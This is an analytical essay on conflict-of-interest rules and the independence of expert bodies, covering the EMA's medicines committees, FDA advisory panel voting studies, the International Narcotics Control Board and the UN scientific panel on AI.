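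The 2025 revision set every cooling-off period at three years, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025). It also barred people with current jobs, consulting roles or shares in medical device companies, and added rules for universities and hospitals. If one unit of a hospital manufactures medicines, the agency can now treat that unit like a drug company without excluding the hospital's other staff. The next review is due by April 2028.

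Management Board members follow similar rules. Before the board's March 2025 meeting, staff compared members' declarations with the agenda, found possible conflicts on three items and warned the people concerned, according to minutes from the European Medicines Agency (2025).

The rules fit decisions about a single product better than they fit general guidance. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* examined the human medicines committee in 2012, 2013 and 2017. Around 40 percent of members declared some interest, and the researchers classed 14 to 18 percent as having a conflict of interest with industry. One member in 2012 had worked on two schizophrenia drugs for the Danish company Lundbeck less than three years earlier. At the time, the committee was responsible for a schizophrenia guideline on which Lundbeck had submitted comments. The 2025 rules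 bar former employees from work on their old employer's medicines, but that restriction still would not obviously cover a guideline that applies to every company.

### The dispute over Hopveus

In 2018 D & A Pharma, a French company, asked the EMA to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The human medicines committee advised against it. The company requested a second examination and asked the committee to consult the agency's standing advisory group on psychiatry. The committee instead convened a temporary group of experts and again advised against approval. The Commission refused the application in July 2020.

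D & A Pharma went to court, arguing in part that the experts had not been impartial. The dispute concerned one member of the temporary group who had worked for the industry on rival medicines, a tie that would give an expert a reason to keep Hopveus off the market. Conflict rules are usually meant to protect patients from a biased approval, but here a company used them to challenge a refusal.

The EU's General Court dismissed the case in March 2022. On 14 March 2024, the Court of Justice, which hears appeals, overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. According to the Court of Justice's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), it ruled that the agency must ensure that its experts have no conflict of interest and cannot leave the applicant to prove that an expert was biased. The judges also found that the agency should have consulted the standing psychiatry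 group, because the company had asked for this in good time and given reasons.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) explains that overlapping roles are enough to compromise what the Court calls objective impartiality, even if the person behaves properly. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the expert had treated Hopveus unfairly, and its judgment did not approve the drug. The judgment undid a decision almost four years old, partly because of the ties of one expert on a group that only advised the committee.

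The agency's neurology advisory group met on 11 March 2024 to discuss Leqembi, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. By 22 March the agency had annulled the group's advice because of possible conflicts of interest, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). The drug's developers had done nothing wrong, but they had to wait for a new meeting.

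### Too few specialists

Strictly excluding experts with conflicts of interest is hardest for rare diseases. A legal commentary on Lexis+ warned that the Hopveus judgment would probably cause difficulties in this field, because few doctors are well qualified and most of those who are inevitably advise drug companies or run their trials.

Suppose 12 doctors in Europe know a disease well, and nine of them are running trials of treatments for it. The EMA's rules exclude all nine from decisions on any medicine for that disease, including medicines from companies they have never worked with. If one of the other three is married to an employee of the company applying for approval, only two can take part. Both may be excellent, but the agency can no longer choose the best people or easily replace one who is busy.

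Patients can have the same problem. EFA (2025), a European patient group, complained that the new rules could exclude the few patients able to take part, just because they had also advised companies on what patients need. The drug companies' association, EFPIA, also stressed the need for expertise when the agency consulted it in 2024. EFA's complaint is harder to dismiss than EFPIA's argument, because EFPIA has an obvious interest in looser rules.

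An American case shows the risk of reviewing a drug without the right specialist. In 2005, an FDA advisory committee considered whether a diabetes drug called muraglitazar harmed the heart. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006), no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. Outside researchers soon reported more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it, and its developers abandoned it.

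The FDA could presumably have found another cardiologist, since the United States has thousands. Lurie and colleagues point out that seven of the 16 committees they studied kept conflicts to 20 percent of attendances or fewer. When an agency can't find experts without conflicts for a common disease, it may not have looked hard enough. For rare diseases, the EMA's use of expert witnesses is a reasonable compromise. The committee hears what they know but can't ask them about points that come up later in its private discussion.

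### Do ties change votes?

The best evidence on whether ties matter comes from the FDA's advisory committees, which debate and vote in public. Their members are mostly outside scientists and doctors, and the FDA makes the final decision.

Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about members' finances. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. The FDA recused members in only about 1 percent of cases.

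The voting analysis was limited to 76 meetings that had voted yes or no on a particular drug. It found no relationship between how many conflicts a panel had and how favourable it was to the drug. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but never reversed a result. The shift in margins is weaker evidence than it looks, because many votes were unanimous, and removing anyone from a panel that voted 12 to 0 in favour shrinks the margin.

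A better test compares members with and without ties at the same meeting, because they all judged the same drug on the same evidence. Members with any tie were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug. Those with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely, although a competitor would normally prefer the drug to fail. Members with ties to the sponsor, the company that makes the drug, were estimated to be less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was consistent with anything from a 61 percent lower chance of a yes vote to a 39 percent higher one.

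The researchers also ran 100,000 simulations in which members with ties voted yes as often as colleagues without ties at the same meeting. Members tied to competitors cast an average of about 30 yes votes in the simulations, but 36 in reality. Perhaps people who work with any drug company tend to think well of the industry's products. The FDA may also have screened out the worst ties to sponsors before the meetings. The data could not distinguish between these explanations and covered only the ties members had reported.

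Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 panel meeting that their analysis excludes because it took place after their study period. The panel considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market despite their risks to the heart. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

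In 2009 ERG, a consultancy hired by the FDA, again examined whether committee members' financial ties affected their votes, using data up to 2008. It found no statistically significant link, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

A much larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), did find one. It used records from 1997 to 2011, covering 1,379 members, 379 meetings and 15,739 individual votes. Pham-Kanter used a statistical model to estimate how each kind of tie changed the odds of a vote in the sponsor's favour.

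Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had odds of voting yes about 1.5 times as high as members with no ties. If an untied member had a 50 percent chance of voting yes, a member tied only to the sponsor would have a chance of about 60 percent. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were five times as high, which would make the chance 83 percent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

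Someone paid by several rival companies depends less on any one of them, which may explain the difference. Companies also tend to hire the most respected specialists, so having many clients may indicate a good reputation in the field. Pham-Kanter did not confirm the earlier result about competitors, and her finding is more reliable because of her sample.

Her study has limits. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, in which case the seat did not change their votes. The estimate for advisory boards also probably rests on fairly few people, since such seats were not among the most common ties. The result for sponsor-only ties is not overwhelming either, because a difference at least this large would appear about 3 percent of the time if these ties had no effect.

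Even a real bias of this size would seldom change an outcome. At a typical meeting in her data, about 13 percent of those present had a reported conflict, or roughly two people on a panel of 15. If both had ties only to the sponsor, and each was ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, the sponsor would gain a fifth of a vote on average. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on a later paper that also found little practical effect on outcomes. Bias is more likely to change the outcome when many members have ties and the vote is close, as with the painkillers.

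These findings suggest that the EMA's ban on current consultants may be stricter than necessary for someone who advises several competing companies. But the Court did not ask for evidence of biased votes, so an applicant could still win a case over an expert whose voting record showed no bias. The agency's committee also has more influence over the final decision than an American one, so a small bias there could do more harm.

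### Patients with sponsors of their own

Most FDA drug committees include one patient representative and one consumer representative. These representatives seldom have direct ties to drug companies, but their organisations often take the companies' money. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined how often this happened. Kanter has also published as Pham-Kanter.

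The study covered 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. It used online searches to find the groups in which each patient or consumer representative was active, then checked whether drug companies had donated to those groups in the year of the meeting. At 38 percent of meetings, the representative was active in a group that a drug company helped to fund. At 11 percent, the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose their links to these groups at the meeting, and the FDA's form barely covers such links.

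These figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group with no published donors had none. They did not test whether the funding changed anyone's vote. A patient might support a risky drug because they would otherwise get worse, regardless of who funds their group. Still, a committee with one patient on it gets a poor sense of what patients want if the drug's maker funds that patient's organisation. The EMA could have the same problem on its safety committee and Management Board, though its rules require experts to declare company grants that support their own work.

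### The American committees in 2026

The FDA has more discretion than the EMA over conflicts. It can let a member with a financial conflict take part if it judges that the need for the person's expertise outweighs the conflict, but it must publish the waiver and its reasons. In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers, and in 2012 it removed the limit.

The FDA now uses waivers sparingly, at least in one sensitive field. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers held between 2018 and 2025. Of 496 invitations, 15 ended in recusal and one in a waiver, for a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. But outsiders cannot check how the FDA decides who has a conflict, because it withdrew its guidance in 2019 and had not replaced it by March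 2026.

Some FDA committees also have an industry representative, who has no vote and is exempt from the conflict rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed, which he presented as a way to restore integrity. The change mainly affected who could speak, since the representatives already could not vote.

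The committees' more serious problem that year was that the FDA seldom consulted them. It held seven drug meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, and went against the committee's vote in three of the seven cases. From 2020 to 2024, it had done so 16 percent of the time. These figures are from the investment bank Jefferies, reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In September 2025, a senior official said he did not think meetings on individual drugs were needed. The decline had started earlier. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the number of votes the FDA sought fell between 2010 and 2021, and that when the agency disagreed with its advisers, it was usually to approve a drug they had opposed.

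The meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, after a gap of nine months. The FDA's cancer committee voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7 to 1 for a new use of another (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). In July a different panel considered peptides, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted to make more widely available. Before that meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, although there was little solid evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

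On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new scientific members and consumer representatives. The health secretary and the FDA's commissioner can also appoint members outside the usual nomination process. An official who wants a particular answer can therefore look for experts who already hold that view and have no financial ties, so they would pass a check of their finances.

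## The International Narcotics Control Board: thirteen individuals with treaty powers

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), in Vienna, oversees the world's legal supply of morphine and other controlled drugs and tries to keep it out of the illegal trade. Its 13 members are experts who serve in a personal capacity, which is rare for the governing board of an international body. They make the Board's decisions themselves, whereas experts at the EMA and the FDA assess medicines but leave the final decision to a public authority.

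The Board began work in March 1968. Its main powers come from the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as amended by the Protocol* (1961), a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The 1972 amendments raised the number of Board members from 11 to 13.

### How a person gets a seat

The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which has 54 member states, elects the members for five-year terms and can re-elect them. Under Article 9 of the Convention, it chooses three from a list of at least five people that the World Health Organization (WHO) draws up. These three must have medical, pharmacological or pharmaceutical experience. Governments nominate the candidates for the other ten seats, which require no particular profession.

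All 13 must be people whose "competence, impartiality and disinterestedness" will inspire general confidence. While in office, they may not hold any position or engage in any activity that could impair their impartiality. Article 9 does not list the forbidden posts. Working for an opioid manufacturer or as a government's drug negotiator would presumably break the rule, but someone who left either job the day before taking office would be eligible. Japan's law on nuclear commissioners is clearer because it names the kinds of employer it forbids. ECOSOC can dismiss an INCB member who breaks the rule, but only if nine Board members recommend it.

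ECOSOC must also consider the importance of including people who know the countries that produce, manufacture and consume drugs, and are "connected with such countries". The drafters evidently saw no conflict of interest in a tie to a country with a stake in the trade. UNODC's *The International Narcotics Control Board enters upon its functions* (1968) describes the first 11 members, six of whom had represented governments in drug negotiations. The first president, Sir Harry Greenfield, had been India's delegate to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body where states make drug policy.

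The founders protected the members better once they were in office. ECOSOC's *Administrative arrangements to ensure the full technical independence* (1967) gave the Board its own secretariat, which must carry out the Board's decisions even though the UN Secretary-General appoints the staff. Only the secretariat may open its incoming mail. The UN pays the members from a separate budget, whose estimates the Board approves before they go to the General Assembly. Members of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, by contrast, depend on the states that nominated them to cover their expenses.

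### A ceiling on morphine

The Board's everyday power is over estimates of how much of each drug countries need for medicine and science. Every government sends it an estimate each year. The Board can demand more information, and it then confirms the estimate or, if the government agrees, changes it. If they disagree, the Board can publish its own figure. If a government sends no estimate, the Board makes one.

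The estimate then limits what the country can make and import. Suppose a country makes no morphine and estimates that it will need 20 kilograms for the year. Governments report their imports and exports every quarter, and by August these reports show that 25 kilograms have arrived. The Board can notify the exporting countries, which must then stop sending morphine for the rest of the year. They can make an exception if the importing country submits a higher estimate, or if they consider a shipment essential for treating the sick. Any excess at the end of the year is deducted from the next year's allowance.

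The Board's work on estimates is regular and mostly technical. When the Board opened its October 2023 session, its Standing Committee on Estimates met first to review countries' requirements (UN Information Service, 2023). Exporting countries have a treaty duty to withhold drugs that would exceed the limits, so the limits can work without Board inspectors at ports.

### The embargo that the Board has never recommended

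Article 14 applies when a government's failure to carry out the Convention seriously endangers the Convention's aims. The Board first asks the government for an explanation or proposes talks, and keeps this confidential. It can then call on the government to fix the problem, or propose a study inside the country, which the government can refuse. If these steps fail, the Board can alert ECOSOC, the Commission and all the parties to the Convention.

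At that point the Board can also recommend that other countries stop exporting drugs to the country, importing drugs from it, or both. Every decision under Article 14 needs the votes of two thirds of the whole Board, or nine of the thirteen members. The Board can meet with only eight members present, but it then can't take such a decision even if all eight agree.

Other states do not have to follow the recommendation. A 1953 treaty had authorised the Board's predecessor to impose a binding embargo on opium, and an early draft of the Single Convention kept this power. *The Spectre of Article 14* (2023), by the drug policy network IDPC and the Swansea University research centre GDPO, describes how the negotiators removed it. The Soviet Union and others objected that it infringed national sovereignty, and some delegates feared giving the Board the "powers of a super-government". The United States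 tried and failed to restore the binding embargo in 1972.

By January 2023 the Board had never recommended an embargo, according to IDPC and GDPO. They cite a 2012 estimate that it had threatened countries with action only about five times. Herbert Schaepe, the Board's secretary from 1991 to 2004, recalled that one case ended because the country did not want ECOSOC to hear that it was in breach of the treaty. The threat may be strong enough that the Board never has to carry it out, or the Board may have avoided disputes it expected to lose. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the early stages of a case are secret.

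Afghanistan is the only country whose case under Article 14 has become public. The Board invoked the article in May 2000, according to UNAMA, the UN's mission there. The article was still in force more than five years later, when President Hamid Karzai met the Board's president in Vienna, and Afghanistan was by far the largest producer of opium poppy (UN Information Service, *Afghan President Meets with INCB President to Assess Progress against Drugs*, 2005). The Board later turned to Article 14 bis, which lets it ask UN bodies to help a country with that country's consent. It described the step as a serious call for further assistance (UN Information Service, 2019). This was a sensible change, since a government that did not control much of its territory could hardly have obeyed an order to stop the opium trade.

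Adolf Lande, a UN official who helped draft the Convention, pointed out in 1962 that an embargo on a country's imports could also endanger supplies for the sick, and would not affect industrial countries that made their own drugs. He thought a ban on buying a country's exports was a more suitable penalty, because it would hurt the country's economy.

### Closed files

The Board publishes an annual report but not the minutes of its meetings, its letters to governments or its reports on country visits. Barrett compared the Board with the UN's human rights committees and found that it had failed to modernise and still used working practices from bodies that no longer exist. Members of the human rights committees also serve in a personal capacity, but the committees question governments in public and publish their conclusions about each country.

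The Board defends its secrecy by arguing that governments will speak frankly only in private. Jagjit Pavadia, then its president, told the Commission in September 2022 that the treaties allow for "extensive confidential dialogue" with a state. The Convention does require the Board to keep its requests and talks confidential in the early stages of Article 14. The rest of the secrecy comes from the 1967 arrangements, which let the Board or the head of its secretariat authorise the release of any document. The Board could therefore publish much more without a treaty amendment.

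Secrecy may also protect members' independence, because a government will find it harder to punish its nominee if it cannot see how they voted. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether members act independently. Minutes that recorded the arguments without the speakers' names would preserve most of the members' protection and let outsiders judge the reasoning.

### Careers in drug enforcement

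Only three members need a medical background, so governments can fill the other ten seats with officials who have spent their careers fighting the drug trade. *The International Narcotics Control Board* (Bewley-Taylor and Trace, 2006) found that the Board's members included police officers. According to Vindobona's *New Leadership Team Elected at the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB)*, the members in 2025 included a former American official responsible for narcotics and law enforcement, someone with a background in Paraguay's anti-drug secretariat, pharmacists and a psychiatrist.

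There is a good case for having some of these people on the board, because a former narcotics official is likely to know how tablets disappear from a hospital store or what a false import certificate looks like. The current president, Turkish forensic scientist Sevil Atasoy, argued during her latest campaign that experience also matters for handling political and operational problems, according to Üsküdar News Agency's *INCB's Sevil Atasoy* (2026).

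A career narcotics official who follows no orders and owns no shares in a drug company may still worry more about theft than about untreated pain, and see every increase in a country's morphine supply mainly as a risk. Serving in a personal capacity does not prevent this bias, and neither do the EMA's rules on financial ties. The remedy is to choose people with different backgrounds, but Article 9 guarantees that for only three seats.

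### Cannabis and the death penalty

Critics also accuse the Board of making statements that go beyond its mandate. Most of the argument concerns cannabis. The Board holds that the Convention allows cannabis to be used only for medicine and science, so a country that lets adults buy it for pleasure is in breach. In 2018, when Canada was preparing to do this, the Board accused it of "disregard of its legal obligations", but Canada went ahead that October.

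The Board calls itself "quasi-judicial", a term the Convention does not use, and the International Court of Justice makes the final ruling in disputes about what the Convention means. But the Board has to interpret the treaty to do its job, because Article 13 requires it to examine whether states have complied. IDPC and GDPO favour legal cannabis markets, yet they think there is a strong legal case for the Board's reading. The charge that the Board exceeds its mandate therefore seems weak on this point.

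The Board was less convincing when it said that a subject was outside its mandate. *Letter to the International Narcotics Control Board on Capital Punishment*, from TNI, a think tank in Amsterdam, complained that the Board had repeatedly refused to give an opinion on executions for drug offences, even when governments imposed the penalty to comply with the drug treaties. The Board changed its position in March 2014 and spoke out against the death penalty for these offences, according to IDPC's *INCB speaks out against death penalty* (2014). It has since also condemned extrajudicial action against drug suspects.

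At the same meeting in 2014, someone asked the Board's president, Raymond Yans, what he could do about countries that were legalising cannabis. He replied that the Board only monitored compliance: "we don't have sanctions, but member states do". He added that any revision of the treaties was up to states. He slightly understated the Board's power over sanctions, because it can recommend an embargo itself and no higher body can overturn the recommendation. But it has apparently never recommended one against Canada or Uruguay, and an embargo that made painkillers scarce to punish cannabis sales would be very hard to defend.

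### Patients without pain relief

The Convention's preamble calls the medical use of narcotic drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering", and Article 9 requires the Board to ensure that enough is available. Critics accuse the Board of concentrating on restriction. In its response to the Board's annual report for 2014, IDPC said the drug control system was in "collective denial" about subjects including access to essential medicines.

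The Board can reply that it has paid more attention to these patients since then. It issued a special supplement on the availability of medicines with its report for 2018, and in 2025 Atasoy urged governments at ECOSOC to consider the right to health, including access to controlled medicines (United Nations (2025)). IDPC and GDPO welcomed the change in their later analysis.

New members could not fix the whole problem, though, because part of it lies in the Board's powers. Exporting countries enforce the upper limit, but nobody enforces a lower one. Suppose the country that estimated 20 kilograms of morphine really needs that much, but next year its government fears addiction and estimates only two. The Board can question the figure and publish a higher one, but it cannot make the government buy or prescribe the other 18 kilograms.

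### The election of April 2026

ECOSOC held its latest election on 8 April 2026. Atasoy, who first joined the Board in 2005, won a fourth term with the most votes. *Algeria Secures Key United Nations Positions, Strengthening Its Multilateral Influence* (Saada, 2026) reports that Younes Zebbiche, an Algerian professor, came second with 36 votes out of 54, well above the 28 he needed. Both will serve from 2027 to 2032. *BM'de Türkiye imzası* (Yeni Akit, 2026) lists the nationalities of the 13 members who will sit on the Board from May 2027. Five will come from Africa and none from the United States or Russia, which in practice both have permanent seats on the IAEA's board.

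Governments largely treat these personal seats as their own. Türkiye's mission to the UN held a reception in New York for Atasoy's candidacy. After her previous election, the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *Press Release Regarding the Election of Professor Sevil Atasoy* (2021) that the result reflected the country's reputable role in international organisations. India's mission called its nominee's re-election in 2024 "a significant triumph for India", according to ThePrint. Even the UN's own account of that vote, *Economic and Social Council Fills Vacancies in 17 Subsidiary Bodies*, reported that the Council had elected "India, Morocco, France, Paraguay and Thailand" to the Board.

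INCB members still have some independence from governments. A government can replace its IAEA governor at any time, but it cannot recall an INCB member during the five-year term. This protection is valuable, and was presumably one reason the UN also chose individuals for its scientific panel on AI. It weakens as the term runs out, because a member in one of the ten government seats needs a new nomination and then the votes of other governments to stay on. In 2019 ECOSOC declined to re-elect the Board's sitting president, Viroj Sumyai (Hallam, 2019, *INCB elections at ECOSOC*). A single term without re-election would remove this pressure, but the Board would lose experienced members sooner.

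The members' independence also gives them no means of making a country comply. They have no trade to withhold and no customs officers, so they rely on the governments they are monitoring. Those governments enforce the limits on morphine imports, which place little burden on them, but nobody has seriously proposed cutting off Canada's medicines for legalizing cannabis. Giving governments seats on the board might not have helped either, as the IAEA's long dispute with Iran suggests.

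Governments may now reconsider the system. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General appointed an independent panel to assess it before a global review in 2029, according to Malay Mail's *UN appoints Malaysia's Dr Adeeba to high-level panel* (2026). One member, Adeeba Kamarulzaman, specialises in infectious diseases and in reducing the harm that drugs do to users. The panel can recommend changes to the Board, but states would have to agree to any that require amending the Convention.

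## The UN scientific panel on AI and the dispute over its independence

The United Nations also chose individuals when it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, like the 13 members of the narcotics board, but they have no power over governments or companies. They assess research on AI and report to governments once a year. Since they published their first report in July 2026, critics have questioned how independent they are of AI companies, governments and the donors who help pay for their work.

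### What the panel may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, asks for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The panel can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects and consult outside experts informally. It may not study military AI. Its co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

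The panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The resolution gives it no right to test models or demand documents from developers, so it must rely on existing research. It has some freedom because nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings, but nobody is required to act on them. The UN panel gives its report to a Dialogue that cannot regulate, whereas the EMA's experts advise a Commission that must decide on each medicine, and the European Union's scientific panel on AI can send formal alerts to a regulator.

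When the panel launched its first report, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, said that not making recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

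Scientific assessment is not fully separate from policy advice. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that people make political assumptions when they decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. A panel that devoted ten pages to cyberattacks and one to working conditions would signal to governments that cyberattacks are the higher priority, even if it made no recommendations.

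### From 2,600 candidates to 40

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to invite applications and recommend 40 people for it to appoint. Members needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the list as a whole had to balance regions, sexes and disciplines. Governments could nominate candidates, but Guterres only had to give these nominations "due consideration". No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

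Working for the UN is the only job that disqualifies a candidate, so a research director at Meta was eligible. The EMA would bar a current drug company employee from its medicines committee, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The Assembly instead required candidates to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date.

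This improved on a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. But the final resolution does not specify who should read the declarations, which interests are too serious to accept, or when a member should withdraw from a discussion. It also does not require the UN to publish the declarations.

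The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, of whom about one in 65 got a seat. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. The same three now supply staff for the panel's secretariat. They helped choose the people their staff now work for, which gives them some potential influence even though the secretariat does not direct the science.

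### The vote of 12 February

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly considered it on 12 February. Appointments like this often pass without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

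The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer.

The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the panel's lack of authority. She may have been thinking of China and Russia, whose nationals hold three of the 40 seats. Her complaint about transparency is more reasonable. The UN has named the selection criteria and the offices that applied them, but its FAQ does not explain how those offices ranked 2,600 people or identify which of the 40 members governments nominated.

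Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The official list describes the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank and the chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. There is no public record of whether he takes instructions from anyone. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. ECOSOC's members, by contrast, can withhold their votes from an individual candidate for the narcotics board.

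Britain supported the panel but asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The resolution had not specified these procedures.

### Where the members come from and who employs them

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality. By UN regional group, 15 of the 40 members come from Western Europe and other states (a group that includes Canada, Australia, Israel and, for this count, the United States), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has more than a third of the seats but only about 30 of the UN's 193 member states, while Africa has a fifth of the seats and 54 member states. Still, a panel chosen only by scientific reputation would probably have had a much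 narrower geographic spread.

Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Six have their main post at a university in the United States, but only two of them are listed as American. The other four are the members from Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Half of the African members work mainly in Europe or North America. Members who work abroad may know their home countries well, but the limit of two people per nationality does not stop members from being concentrated in a few rich countries' universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two professors on the panel, the most that the limit on affiliations allows.

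Most members work at universities:

| Main employer in the official biography | Members | Which ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University | 26 | Among them Montréal, Princeton, Makerere and Tokyo |
| Company | 7 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS |
| Public research body | 3 | CSIRO, AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 | PATH, Rappler |
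| None given | 2 | |

Seven members are therefore insiders, if the AI industry includes companies that mainly apply the technology. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an employee on the panel. The count of seven excludes part-time and past ties. At least three of the academics founded or co-founded AI firms, and Jian Wang, the director of Zhejiang Lab, founded Alibaba Cloud. Some members also hold government roles. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chairs the Japanese Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy.

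Guterres told the panel's first meeting that its members' assessments were independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN (Guterres, 2026, *AI panel races against time*). This accurately describes their duties, but an employee of Google DeepMind who serves in a personal capacity still depends on the company for a salary.

### Two other ways to fill a panel

The UN had included people from the leading developers on an earlier AI body. In 2023 Guterres set up a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI, which included government officials and company employees. One co-chair, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google, and the other, Carme Artigas, was a Spanish government official. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members. The body's final report, in 2024, proposed both the present panel and the Global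 Dialogue.

The Advisory Body's task was to recommend policy, which gave its members' employers a more direct stake in the result. An OpenAI executive who helps design the international governance of AI is also helping decide how OpenAI is governed. The scientific panel cannot make recommendations, so in principle a biased member could do less damage. But people expect policy advice to reflect interests, and they may be less alert to bias when a panel calls its work scientific.

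The *International AI Safety Report*, which began after an international summit in Britain in 2023, separates its writers from governments and companies. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. Bengio chairs this project too, and leads the team of more than 30 people who write the text. None of the writers is listed as working for a frontier developer. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the writers had full discretion over the content.

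Companies take part only as reviewers. Eighteen of them commented on the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A larger number of civil society groups also commented. The writers decided which suggestions to adopt, so a company could point out that its safety test had been misdescribed but had no control over the final wording. The UN panel, by contrast, has company employees among its authors.

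However, the report depends heavily on one government and one scientist. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat, and the rest comes from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a critical essay, describes how the British government awarded Mila a £720,000 contract without competition in 2025, partly because Bengio chaired the report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British programme that funds research he leads at LawZero, his non-profit. Kahl objects that each role may be properly supervised while nobody reviews them together, but he does not allege that anyone broke a rule.

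The two projects also share people. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. If the two reports agree, governments should not treat this as confirmation by two entirely separate groups.

### How far away to keep governments

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They help decide which questions it studies, comment on its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. A plenary of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

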